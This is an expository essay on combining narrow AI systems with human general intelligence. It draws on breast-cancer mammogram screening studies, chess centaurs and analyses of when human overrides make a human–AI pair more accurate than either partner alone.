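# Combining Narrow AI Systems with Human General Intelligence: Division of Labour and Safe Deployment

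## Narrow machines, general human intelligence and the question of combining them

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work on the same task or on different parts of it. The case for combining them is that many AI systems do one kind of task very well but fail outside it, while people are slower and less consistent but can cope with situations nobody planned for. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed such a partnership as early as 1960. Experiments are needed to determine whether the pair does better than either partner alone. Whether it is safer is a separate question with a partly different answer.

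Breast-cancer screening is a good running example because researchers have measured how well AI programs, radiologists and the two together perform on very large numbers of women.

### A program that reads mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In most countries with screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, though in the United States usually only one does. A woman whose images look suspicious comes back for more tests. A mammogram-reading program scores how suspicious the same images look. The clinic chooses a threshold, and the program flags every examination that scores at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not flag.

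AI programs are good at detecting breast cancer on mammograms. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*) ran Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader flagged 43.7%, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2% respectively. Both sensitivities look low because the count included cancers found up to 39 months later. Such programs also help in live screening. In a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading caught 73.8%, both with a specificity of 98.5% (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists still read every examination, so the trial measured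 the combined performance of the program and the radiologists.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three makers. With the same threshold for all machines, the program flagged 67 of the 74 known cancers on Siemens images but only 23 of the 35 on Philips images. Radiologists working without the program had found 33 of those 35. This comparison slightly favours the radiologists, because most of the known cancers are known because they found them, and 35 is a small sample. According to an executive of the program's manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that this explains the gap, but say that differences in image processing or quality might. With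 a lower threshold for the Philips machine, the program flagged 27 of the 35 cancers, still well short of the radiologists' 33.

The case is instructive because the failure was easy to miss. The program's licence covered all three machines, and it produced no error message on the Philips images, only lower scores. The cancers that radiologists had found in those images had a median score of 28 out of 100, against 75 on the Siemens machine. Neither the screening programme nor its radiologists knew of the difference at first.

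The other weak spot is the patient's history. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins. Among women without cancer, the program put 2.7% of those with no earlier procedure into its highest risk category, compared with 5.9% of those who had had breast surgery and 6.2% of those with a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the tissue. It did not miss a significantly larger share of cancers in women with these histories, but it raised false alarms about twice as often. In one case, it flagged the scar of an old operation. Earlier examinations settled the matter by showing that the scar had not changed, which the new image alone could not show.

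A detail in the British data also supports this. At a woman's first screening, when there are no earlier images to consult, Google's system recalled fewer women than the first human reader did (7.1% against 11.8%), but at later screenings it recalled more. One would expect that pattern if much of the radiologist's advantage comes from comparing new images with earlier ones.

### Narrow competence and general intelligence

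Narrow competence is reliable performance on a limited kind of task under limited conditions, with no assurance beyond them. The conditions matter as much as the task, so the Swiss program is more accurately described as "reads mammograms from these machines, at this threshold" than as "reads mammograms". Conditions can also change while people still regard the task as the same. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same maker. When they installed the system at London screening sites in 2023, with a threshold set on images from 2016, it flagged so many women that they had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, a British equipment survey, found that settings differed across machines and that several versions of one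 maker's software were in use at the same time.

A system's competence boundary is the limit of the cases on which someone has shown that it performs well. The system may also perform well beyond that boundary, as the Johns Hopkins program did when it went on finding cancers in women with scars, but nobody is justified in relying on it there until someone has tested it on such cases.

The definition refers only to a task and its conditions, not to how the system works inside, so it covers two different kinds of machine. A single-purpose system, such as the mammogram program, can do only one task. A general-purpose model is an AI system, such as a large language model, that people can use for many kinds of task, though its reliability varies across them. If a hospital has tested such a model only on drafting letters, then the model's competence is narrow for that hospital's purposes, however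 good it may be at mathematics.

General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including unforeseen ones. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) contrast people's general intelligence, which lets them reason about diverse problems, with AI systems' computing power, which lets those systems do specific tasks that people find hard. For example, a radiologist using an unfamiliar scanner can notice that the images look odd and phone the person who installed it. The same radiologist, on seeing a scar, can check the patient's file.

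People can attempt many kinds of task, but they are not good at all of them. They are slow. At the London sites, the program's reading was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after the examination, and the first human reading after 2.08 days, though most of that time was presumably spent in a queue. People also have limited memories. The program in the Swiss study learned from about six million images. At four images and two and a half minutes per examination, a radiologist would need about thirty years of full-time reading to see that many, and would not remember most of them.

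Radiologists disagree with one another, and probably with themselves on another day. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for breast imaging, reproduce the mammograms of a woman with an invasive cancer whom only 4 of 14 radiologists recalled when they read without AI. Twelve of 14 recalled a healthy woman. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, found in German screening data that a single radiologist catches about 87% of the cancers that two readers catch between them; double reading exists to catch the other 13%.

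### Better than the person, or better than both

"The combination works" can mean two things. Augmentation means that the human with the machine does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the human with the machine does better than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used one design for several tasks, among them spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The shares of correct answers were:

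| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, which is a sizeable augmentation. But the AI alone scored 73%, so if only accuracy mattered, it would have been better to use the AI without people. With the birds, people and the AI together did better than either did alone, which is synergy.

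Let *L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>M</sub> and *L*<sub>T</sub> be the errors of the human, the machine and the team on the same set of cases. Augmentation means that *L*<sub>T</sub> < *L*<sub>H</sub>, and synergy means that *L*<sub>T</sub> < min(*L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>M</sub>). *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) calls the second condition complementarity. The paper points out that this condition is relative, so a very inaccurate person and a very inaccurate program can satisfy it if the team is slightly more accurate than either alone. It also points out that the condition is retrospective, since we can check it only on cases whose true answers are already known. Augmentation was the usual result in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, but synergy was not.

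A lack of synergy is not enough to conclude that the human should be removed, because the errors in these formulas are averages over tested cases, and the concern with a narrow system is how it performs on cases the test left out. On Siemens scanners, the Swiss program caught 67 of 74 cancers and the radiologists caught 62, though the program raised many more false alarms. On the Philips scanner, the program caught only 23 of 35, while the radiologists caught 33. A clinic that had tested the program only on its Siemens scanners would not have seen this reversal, and it might later buy a different scanner, as one site in that study did midway.

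As a rough calculation, suppose that keeping a person in the process lowers sensitivity by *c* points on cases inside the competence boundary and raises it by *g* points on cases outside it, and that a share *p* of the cancers lies outside. On sensitivity alone, the person is worth keeping when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*. If *c* is one point and *g* is 29 points, the gap between radiologists and the program on the Philips images, the person is worth keeping once more than about one cancer in thirty falls outside the boundary. In the Swiss programme, a quarter of all mammograms came from the Philips machine. The calculation is biased towards keeping the person in one respect, because it assumes that radiologists read as well with a reassuring low score on the screen as with no score.

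There are also reasons to involve a human that are unrelated to sensitivity. Ferrario and colleagues list accountability and legal compliance among the considerations that relative accuracy leaves out, and Blum and colleagues note that letting a program recall women with no radiologist involved would be neither legal nor ethical in practice. Every program also fails to process some images, which a person then has to read.

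### Three ways to divide the work

Work can be divided by case, with some examinations going to the machine and the rest to a human. Leibig and colleagues simulated this with a program that kept the examinations it could classify with high certainty and passed the others to a radiologist. The program was less accurate than the radiologist when used alone on every examination, but the split raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, because the program kept only the cases it classified well. Clinics have since tried this on patients. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports a prospective study in which radiologists did not read the two-thirds of examinations that the program rated low-risk. Detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%.

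Work can be divided by subtask, so that the human and the machine do different parts of every case. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue for arrangements of this kind. In one version, the AI gathers the clinical background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the images. In another, the radiologist interprets the images first and the AI then drafts the report. There is little evidence on such arrangements, as only three of the more than one hundred experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance.

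When work is divided by role, both partners address the whole question, and one proposes while the other checks. Either can go first. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which human readers reached a decision without the AI's opinion. If they had decided against recall and the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again. When the AI goes first, the human has to catch its mistakes, and how often they do so varies a good deal with the kind of mistake. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about harmless coarse calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

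Real arrangements mix division by case with division by role. In the Swedish trial, the program divided the work by case when it assigned each examination to one or two radiologists, and by role when it marked suspicious spots for them to accept or dismiss.

### Two kinds of machine, two forms of the question

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are no longer narrow in the way a mammogram program is. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics, and reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick considers the model "almost" artificial general intelligence, or a "jagged" form of it. "Jagged" also fits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on the mathematical part of an index of AI capabilities but trailed an earlier Claude model on the programming part (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads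 on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The index comes from the research group Epoch AI, which has also tested the models on its own office work, from graphic design to planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two best models scored 65% on average against the standards the group applies to its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none of the six she tested met the standard for an employee.

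Single-purpose systems are still in use. American regulators have cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported mammography.

So the question of combining takes two forms. For a single-purpose system, someone can specify in advance which cases it is competent to handle, such as images from certain scanner models or women of certain ages. All other cases go to a person, and the hard part is recognising them. A general-purpose model comes with no such list. It will usually try to answer whatever it receives, may be better than its supervisor at much of the work, and has weaknesses scattered among its strengths. It might even take over part of the radiologist's role, since a language model can read a patient's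 file and find an earlier operation, but a hospital would have to test whether it does so reliably. As of August 2025, Schiaffino and colleagues knew of no language model in clinical use for breast imaging.

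## The argument that human and machine strengths complement each other

A mammogram program scores an image within minutes, and a radiologist can look up the operation that left a scar on it. It seems to follow that the two together should read mammograms better than either alone. People made this kind of argument long before such programs existed, and it has several steps:

1. Machines and people are good at different things.
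2. These differences are stable.
3. The work divides along them.
4. The two partners can coordinate their parts at an acceptable cost.
5. So the pair does better than either alone.

The argument concludes that humans and machines will achieve synergy, so their strengths must differ in skills that the job itself uses. Someone who is better than a chess program at teaching children the game does not improve the program's moves. If the machine is better at everything but does not have time to do it all, comparative advantage still gives the person work, but this saves machine time and does not make the answers more accurate. The differences must also be stable if people are to make long-term plans around them. A person and a machine can work well together this year even if the difference between them will be gone next year, but a hospital that trains radiologists for a decade is relying on the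 difference to last.

### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) began from a study of his own work, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. In 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he counted as technical thinking. He spent about 85% of that time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then saw the answer in seconds.

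His division of labour follows from that record. People set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers turn the hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions.

Licklider also gave people the job of handling very improbable situations. Each is rare, but he pointed out that the sum of their probabilities "is often much too large to neglect". An unfamiliar scanner or an old scar is such a situation. In 1960, a computer halted when it met an alternative its programmers had not foreseen, so people could tell when they were needed, but the Swiss mammogram program gave no such signal on the Philips images.

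He also saw practical difficulties in the partnership. Computers were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he proposed that many users share each machine. He considered the gap between human and computer languages a serious obstacle. He also did not expect the work to divide neatly in every case. If a person and a computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests what the person was already inclined to do, it is hard to say what each contributed.

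Licklider expected the partnership between people and machines to be temporary, unlike many who later repeated his argument. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He qualified even the human role of setting goals, assigning it to people "at least in the early years". His case for building the partnership requires only that the interim last long enough to justify the effort.

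### What people and machines are better at

The best-known inventory of the differences is older still. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control, which included eleven statements about who does what better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them. In slightly shortened form:

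| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
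| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors limited their claims to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. The left-hand column has not held up well. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people from 103 countries about the list's statements. The respondents rated machines above people at detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities Fitts had credited to people. The survey collected opinions and did not measure performance, but the mammogram programs support the respondents' view on perception. Inductive reasoning is also doubtful as a human advantage because, as de Winter and Dodou note, machine learning is a form of it.

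Fitts himself gave a reason in 1962 to expect such losses. He argued that if we understand how a person performs a function, we can use that as a model to program a computer to do it at least as well, so a machine's failure shows only our ignorance of psychology. Machine learning strengthens this argument because engineers no longer need that understanding. With enough images, they can train a program to read mammograms without a theory of how radiologists do it.

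The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could already play board games and do well on intelligence tests, which adults find hard, but could barely see or move around a room, which a one-year-old does without effort. He attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement but very little time to work on abstract reasoning. If he was right, we are poor judges of which tasks are difficult, because the hardest ones feel easy to us, and giving machines the parts of a job that look simple will often be a mistake. His observation supports the premise that people and machines are good at different things, but it doesn't show that they always will be, and machine vision has improved enormously since he wrote.

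Some people think that part of the difference is permanent. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues that language models extend patterns found in text, while experience of the world keeps correcting what people believe. It concludes that models face a "structural boundary" when combining concepts in really new ways. Part of its evidence is that, as models grow, their fluency and factual recall improve much faster than their ability to reason by combining concepts. But slow improvement doesn't show that a boundary exists, and the physics problems that Claude Fable 5.2 solved are some evidence against it. Unless people deliberately keep AI narrow, there seems to be little reason to treat any line of the Fitts list as fixed.

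### Dividing the work changes the work

Even if these differences hold for now, a job may not divide neatly along them. Dekker and Woods (2002) made the best-known objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A designer who uses such a list assumes that the machine takes over one part of the work and leaves the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods reply that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. De Winter and Dodou quote them as rejecting the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses".

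Breast screening fits the objection well, because Google's program created new tasks. Its threshold had to be reset at the London sites, and a radiologist who sees its score must also judge, on every examination, how far to trust it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the comparison had another odd effect. The discipline that Fitts helped to found tried to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they were compared with. If it succeeds, it reduces the difference between people and machines that the partnership is supposed to use.

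De Winter and Dodou defend the list on two grounds. Because it includes improvisation and judgement as human strengths, it does not treat people as interchangeable with machines. It also gives a definite answer about what to automate, unlike the critics' appeals to partnership and teamwork, which are hard to test. They also show that the list describes practice fairly well, since engineers have mostly automated routine tasks and left diagnosis and planning to people. This supports the list as a description of what engineers automate, but it does not show that the resulting pairs perform better than either partner would alone, which the argument requires. Fitts was less attached to the list than its defenders are. In 1962 he wrote of having fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list", and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

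Instead of asking which tasks humans should do and which machines should do, Dekker and Woods would ask, "How do we make them get along together?" Chess players have been working on that question since 1998, and their progress can be measured by game results.

### Chess with a clock

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. Players call a person and engine working together a centaur. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) explains that the engine was meant to calculate and check tactics while the person supplied strategic judgement and long plans. This is very close to Licklider's division.

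The best evidence for synergy comes from eight "freestyle" chess tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, which people, engines and centaurs (people playing with engines) could all enter. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that a centaur consistently took first place. Engines were already stronger than any person by then, so the people in the winning teams were improving the play of a stronger partner. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2005 at the latest.

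Tournament wins are a crude measure, since the winners might simply have had better computers. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves themselves. It compares 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 85 were freestyle. However, the freestyle teams did slightly worse on the average size of errors. This may be because the computers that did best on that measure had more time to think. They had two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the game and a few seconds more per move. The teams seem to have had a real advantage, though a smaller one than the list of winners suggests.

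Meanwhile, the human role in centaur teams was changing. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov noticed that as engines improved, people moved from devising strategy to a kind of "quality control". Ciancarini and Pareschi review tournament evidence that, once strong engines came in, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines began to matter.

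Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulation to study why a gain appears or disappears. One partner, Maia, is a program that imitates a strong amateur. The other, Leela, learned chess only by playing against itself. When they disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their two suggestions. The researchers first made the partners about equally strong and played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

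| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team, with a manager trained on this pair's results | 0.54 |
| Team, with an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing for itself at its deepest setting, but it was only a moderately good manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when two weaker players had to. The trained manager did better although it saw only the position and not the suggested moves, because knowing the partners mattered more than knowing more chess.

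They then gave Maia stronger and stronger partners. With a somewhat stronger Leela, the team still gained a little. With much stronger versions, neither manager benefited from Maia's moves, although the oracle still did. Part of the oracle's success must come from foresight, since anyone who can simulate the opponent will benefit from having a second move to choose from, even a poor one. But the result suggests that Maia still had good moves in a few important positions and that no realistic manager could tell which ones. If so, the partners' strengths still differed, but the managers could not divide the work to use them.

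A person who works with a much stronger engine is in the same position. Overriding the engine helps only if the overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce, and a better engine leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Ciancarini and Pareschi call such human intervention an "asymmetric error channel". For fast chess, this claim is theoretical rather than measured. One participant in the forum discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* mentions the overwhelming dominance of engines over centaurs at faster speeds, but cites no results. There seems to be no recent series of events like those of 2005 to 2008.

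### Chess with days to think

Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, wrote that the strongest chess player of the day was "neither a human, nor a computer, but a human team using computers". They meant this as a model for work in general, and said a doctor using IBM's Watson system would diagnose better than either the doctor or Watson alone. They gave no chess results or trials of doctors to support this. They were more cautious than those who quote the chess line, recommending such partnerships for the "short to medium term" and saying it was unclear how well they would work.

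By 2017 the last of those freestyle tournaments was nine years old, but correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, offered better support for the argument. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how a person could still beat an opponent who had an engine. In one game, an opening book gave a move that engines also rated highly because it won a pawn. The move led to a certain draw in the endgame, but that was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Edwards found a different move, which led to a won endgame. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that people and engines had both overlooked because it seems at first to lose a piece. He describes the move as "human inspired and computer confirmed".

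Wins became rare after engines based on neural networks arrived. Hans Berliner had won the fifth world correspondence championship with a score of plus 12. Edwards won the 32nd with plus 2. One of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other, according to a participant in the forum discussion, came when an opponent left the tournament. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 games in the 33rd final were drawn and that the only ten wins followed the sudden death of one of the players. Ten people shared the title. The 34th final is still going on. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of its games, all of them draws, according to the next year's report (Tani, 2026).

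The draws do not prove that people now add nothing. Every player in these finals is a person with an engine, so the finals don't compare centaurs with engines playing alone. Chess may also be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case a small human contribution would not show in the results. The draws do show that no finalist adds enough to beat another finalist with similar equipment. People in the forum discussion proposed testing the human contribution directly, either by having Edwards play, with all his usual tools, against an engine that a novice operates, or by having 100 correspondence players each play the top three engines. Nobody seems to have published such a test with current engines.

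The fact that people still play is weak evidence either way. Tani reports that entries for the championship's preliminary rounds rose by 23% in 2026, while the finalists were drawing all their games. People may well play because they enjoy it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* gives enjoyment as one of three reasons to expect people to stay involved after machines surpass them, along with long transitions and legal requirements for human oversight.

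### From chess to open-ended work

Chess is strong evidence against the premise that the differences between human and machine strengths are stable. In 1998 it was reasonable to think that people understood strategy and engines calculated. The human share then shrank to checking the engine's proposals, running the engines and researching openings, and Edwards now thinks the main remaining hope for people is very slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. Even so, he was still winning with his own discoveries about twelve years after engines had overtaken the best players. People may therefore still have something to add after a machine can beat them, but a team's advantage over the machine may not last.

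The chess case is much weaker evidence about work that is not a game. The rules of chess fix the goal and determine who has won. Even an improbable position is still a chess position, and everything relevant to the next move is on the board or in the record of the game. Chess therefore leaves out nearly everything that Licklider reserved for people. It tests only what happens inside the competence boundary as a machine improves. By contrast, a radiologist who consults a patient's file uses information that no improvement in reading the image would supply.

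People could still lose their share of open-ended work, since a hospital could give the file to a general-purpose model too. Open-ended work also lacks the game results that let chess players judge how well they were doing. In one game of the final he won, Edwards spent nearly forty moves forcing an opponent to advance a pawn, a sequence he said no computer would consider or find. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves. In a hospital or an office, where nobody records a result for each decision, an effort like that could be mistaken for a valuable human contribution for years.

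## When a human and a machine together are more accurate than either

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and subject to predict whether the professor will go to the cinema tonight. The formula puts the chance at 90%. If we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should ignore the formula, which does not include broken legs. In a broken-leg case, a person rightly departs from the machine's prediction, typically because of a rare fact that the machine does not take into account. An example is a radiologist dismissing an alarm about a scar that the patient's file explains.

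In such cases a person can improve on a machine that is usually better. But a person who can override the machine will sometimes do so when the machine is right. An observer might notice that the professor looks tired and predict a night at home, although tired professors may go to the cinema as often as anyone else. Whether the pair is more accurate than the machine alone depends on whether the overrides correct more errors than they introduce, and we can't work that out from the average accuracy of the person and the machine.

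### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, measure this by counting patterns of right and wrong answers. For each decision, they record whether the human's first judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. Pattern 101 means the human was right, the machine was wrong and the final decision was right.

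The table shows how often each of the eight patterns occurred in two studies of medical professionals from across Europe. In one, they rated the activity of a patient's ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. In the other, they judged possible bleeding from short videos. Each study used 30 cases. Participants gave a first judgement, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision.

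| Pattern | What happened | Colitis | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, and so is the final decision | 2,933 | 3,219 |
| 110 | Both right, but the human switches to a wrong answer | 15 | 53 |
| 101 | Human right, machine wrong, human overrides | 494 | 410 |
| 100 | Human right, machine wrong, human gives way | 141 | 75 |
| 011 | Human wrong, machine right, human gives way | 174 | 376 |
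| 010 | Human wrong, machine right, human overrides | 345 | 649 |
| 001 | Both wrong, but the human switches to the right answer | 52 | 4 |
| 000 | Both wrong, and so is the final decision | 182 | 363 |

Suppose that whenever the human and the machine agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Then patterns 110 and 001 never occur. The final decision does better than the machine only in pattern 101 and worse only in pattern 010, so the pair beats the machine exactly when

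Pr(101) > Pr(010).

Campagner and his co-authors call this condition human correction. It means that when the human overrides the machine, the human is right more often than not. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the human exactly when

Pr(011) > Pr(100).

Algorithmic correction means that when the human gives way, the machine is right more often than not. If the final decision never departs from an answer the human and machine share, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for synergy. If it sometimes does, each condition must hold by a margin larger than the net loss from those departures, Pr(110) − Pr(001).

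The theorem follows from counting alone, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful because it shows what to count and why average accuracy is not enough to predict how well the pair will do. A machine that is more accurate than the human must be right more often than the human when they disagree, but the pair's accuracy also depends on which disagreements the human concedes.

### Why one pair won and the other did not

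In the colitis study, the clinicians' first judgements were right 82.6% of the time, the machine's 80.0%, and the final decisions 84.2%. The clinicians overrode the machine correctly 494 times and incorrectly 345 times, and deferred to it correctly 174 times and incorrectly 141 times. Both correction conditions held, and the pair was more accurate than either alone.

However, the theorem's assumption did not quite hold. The clinicians changed an answer that the machine had agreed with 67 times, and 52 of those changes were for the better. Together, the 67 changes account for more than half of the pair's gain over the clinicians alone, which was only 70 decisions out of 4,336. Neither correction condition explains why the clinicians made these changes or why most of them were improvements.

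In the bleeding study, the clinicians' first judgements were right 73.0% of the time, the machine's answers 83.5% and the clinicians' final decisions 77.9%. The clinicians overrode the machine correctly 410 times and wrongly 649 times. The machine helped them, but they would have done better still by accepting its answer every time.

Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which people rely too heavily on a strong machine and stop correcting it. Their own counts for the bleeding study don't fit that explanation well. The clinicians overrode the machine in 70% of disagreements, almost as often as in the colitis study (73%). When they were right and the machine was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 78% for colitis. But the machine was right in 68% of the disagreements about bleeding and only 45% of those about colitis, so the clinicians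 should have overridden it much less often for bleeding. To beat the machine, they would have had to accept about 290 more of its correct answers while keeping all their correct overrides.

Campagner and his co-authors analysed seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. In all seven, the final decisions were more accurate than the clinicians' first judgements. The three with synergy were the only ones in which the clinicians were initially more accurate than the machine. This may be because clinicians mostly keep their own answers and improve on them a little, which is enough for synergy only if they were already more accurate than the machine.

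None of these studies was a controlled test of the theory. Where the AI makes mistakes largely determines how much a pair can gain, and in five of the seven studies the AI was simulated, so its mistakes depended on the researchers' design. Only one of those five produced synergy, while both studies that used a working AI system did. Seven studies are too few to draw firm conclusions from that difference, and the thousands of decisions about colitis and bleeding concern only 30 cases each.

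### Differences in ability and in information

A better test would change where the machine's mistakes fall but not how many it makes. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, asking 144 people to name the objects in 15 distorted photographs. People working alone got about 30% wrong. Each person then worked with one of two image-recognition programs, both of which got 4 of the 15 pictures (26.7%) wrong. The researchers had trained one program in the ordinary way and the other to do well on pictures that people find hard, so more of the second program's mistakes fell on pictures that people find easy.

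People got 24.7% of the pictures wrong with the ordinary program and 14.6% wrong with the other. There was more to gain with the second program because either it or the person was right about nearly every picture. People also captured 89% of the gain they could have made by always choosing the better answer, compared with 58% with the ordinary program. Presumably it is easy to notice that a program is wrong about a picture you can recognise yourself.

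This is good evidence that where errors occur matters, but the experiment doesn't account for the specially trained program's lower overall accuracy. On the full set of test pictures, it was wrong 33.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary program. The researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the two would be equally accurate. A hospital could not choose its patients that way, and would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for more useful mistakes.

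Hemmer and his co-authors call this kind of difference capability asymmetry: both partners see the same picture but process it differently. The other source of useful differences is information asymmetry, where one partner knows something that the other does not. They tested it by asking 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses with help from a program. The program used the street, the city, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of each house. The average errors were:

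| | Person alone | Program alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| With a photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, the pair was not significantly more accurate than the program. With it, the pair was more accurate by about $15,000, although the people's own estimates were still much worse than the program's. A person can therefore help a more accurate program by supplying a relevant fact it lacks. But this advantage existed because the researchers withheld the photographs from the program, and it would probably shrink if a program could use them.

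When the answer is a number, averaging the person's and the program's estimates can also improve accuracy. If a house is worth $500,000 and the person estimates $450,000 while the program estimates $560,000, the average of $505,000 is closer than either, because the errors lie on opposite sides of the true value and partly cancel. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged this way because there is no answer in between.

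### Shared errors

If a human and a machine are wrong about the same cases, neither can correct the other. In the bleeding study, both were wrong about the same case 367 times. Given how often each was wrong, we would expect about 230 shared errors if their errors were independent. In the colitis study, there were 234 shared errors, and we would expect about 151. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because some cases are hard for humans and machines alike.

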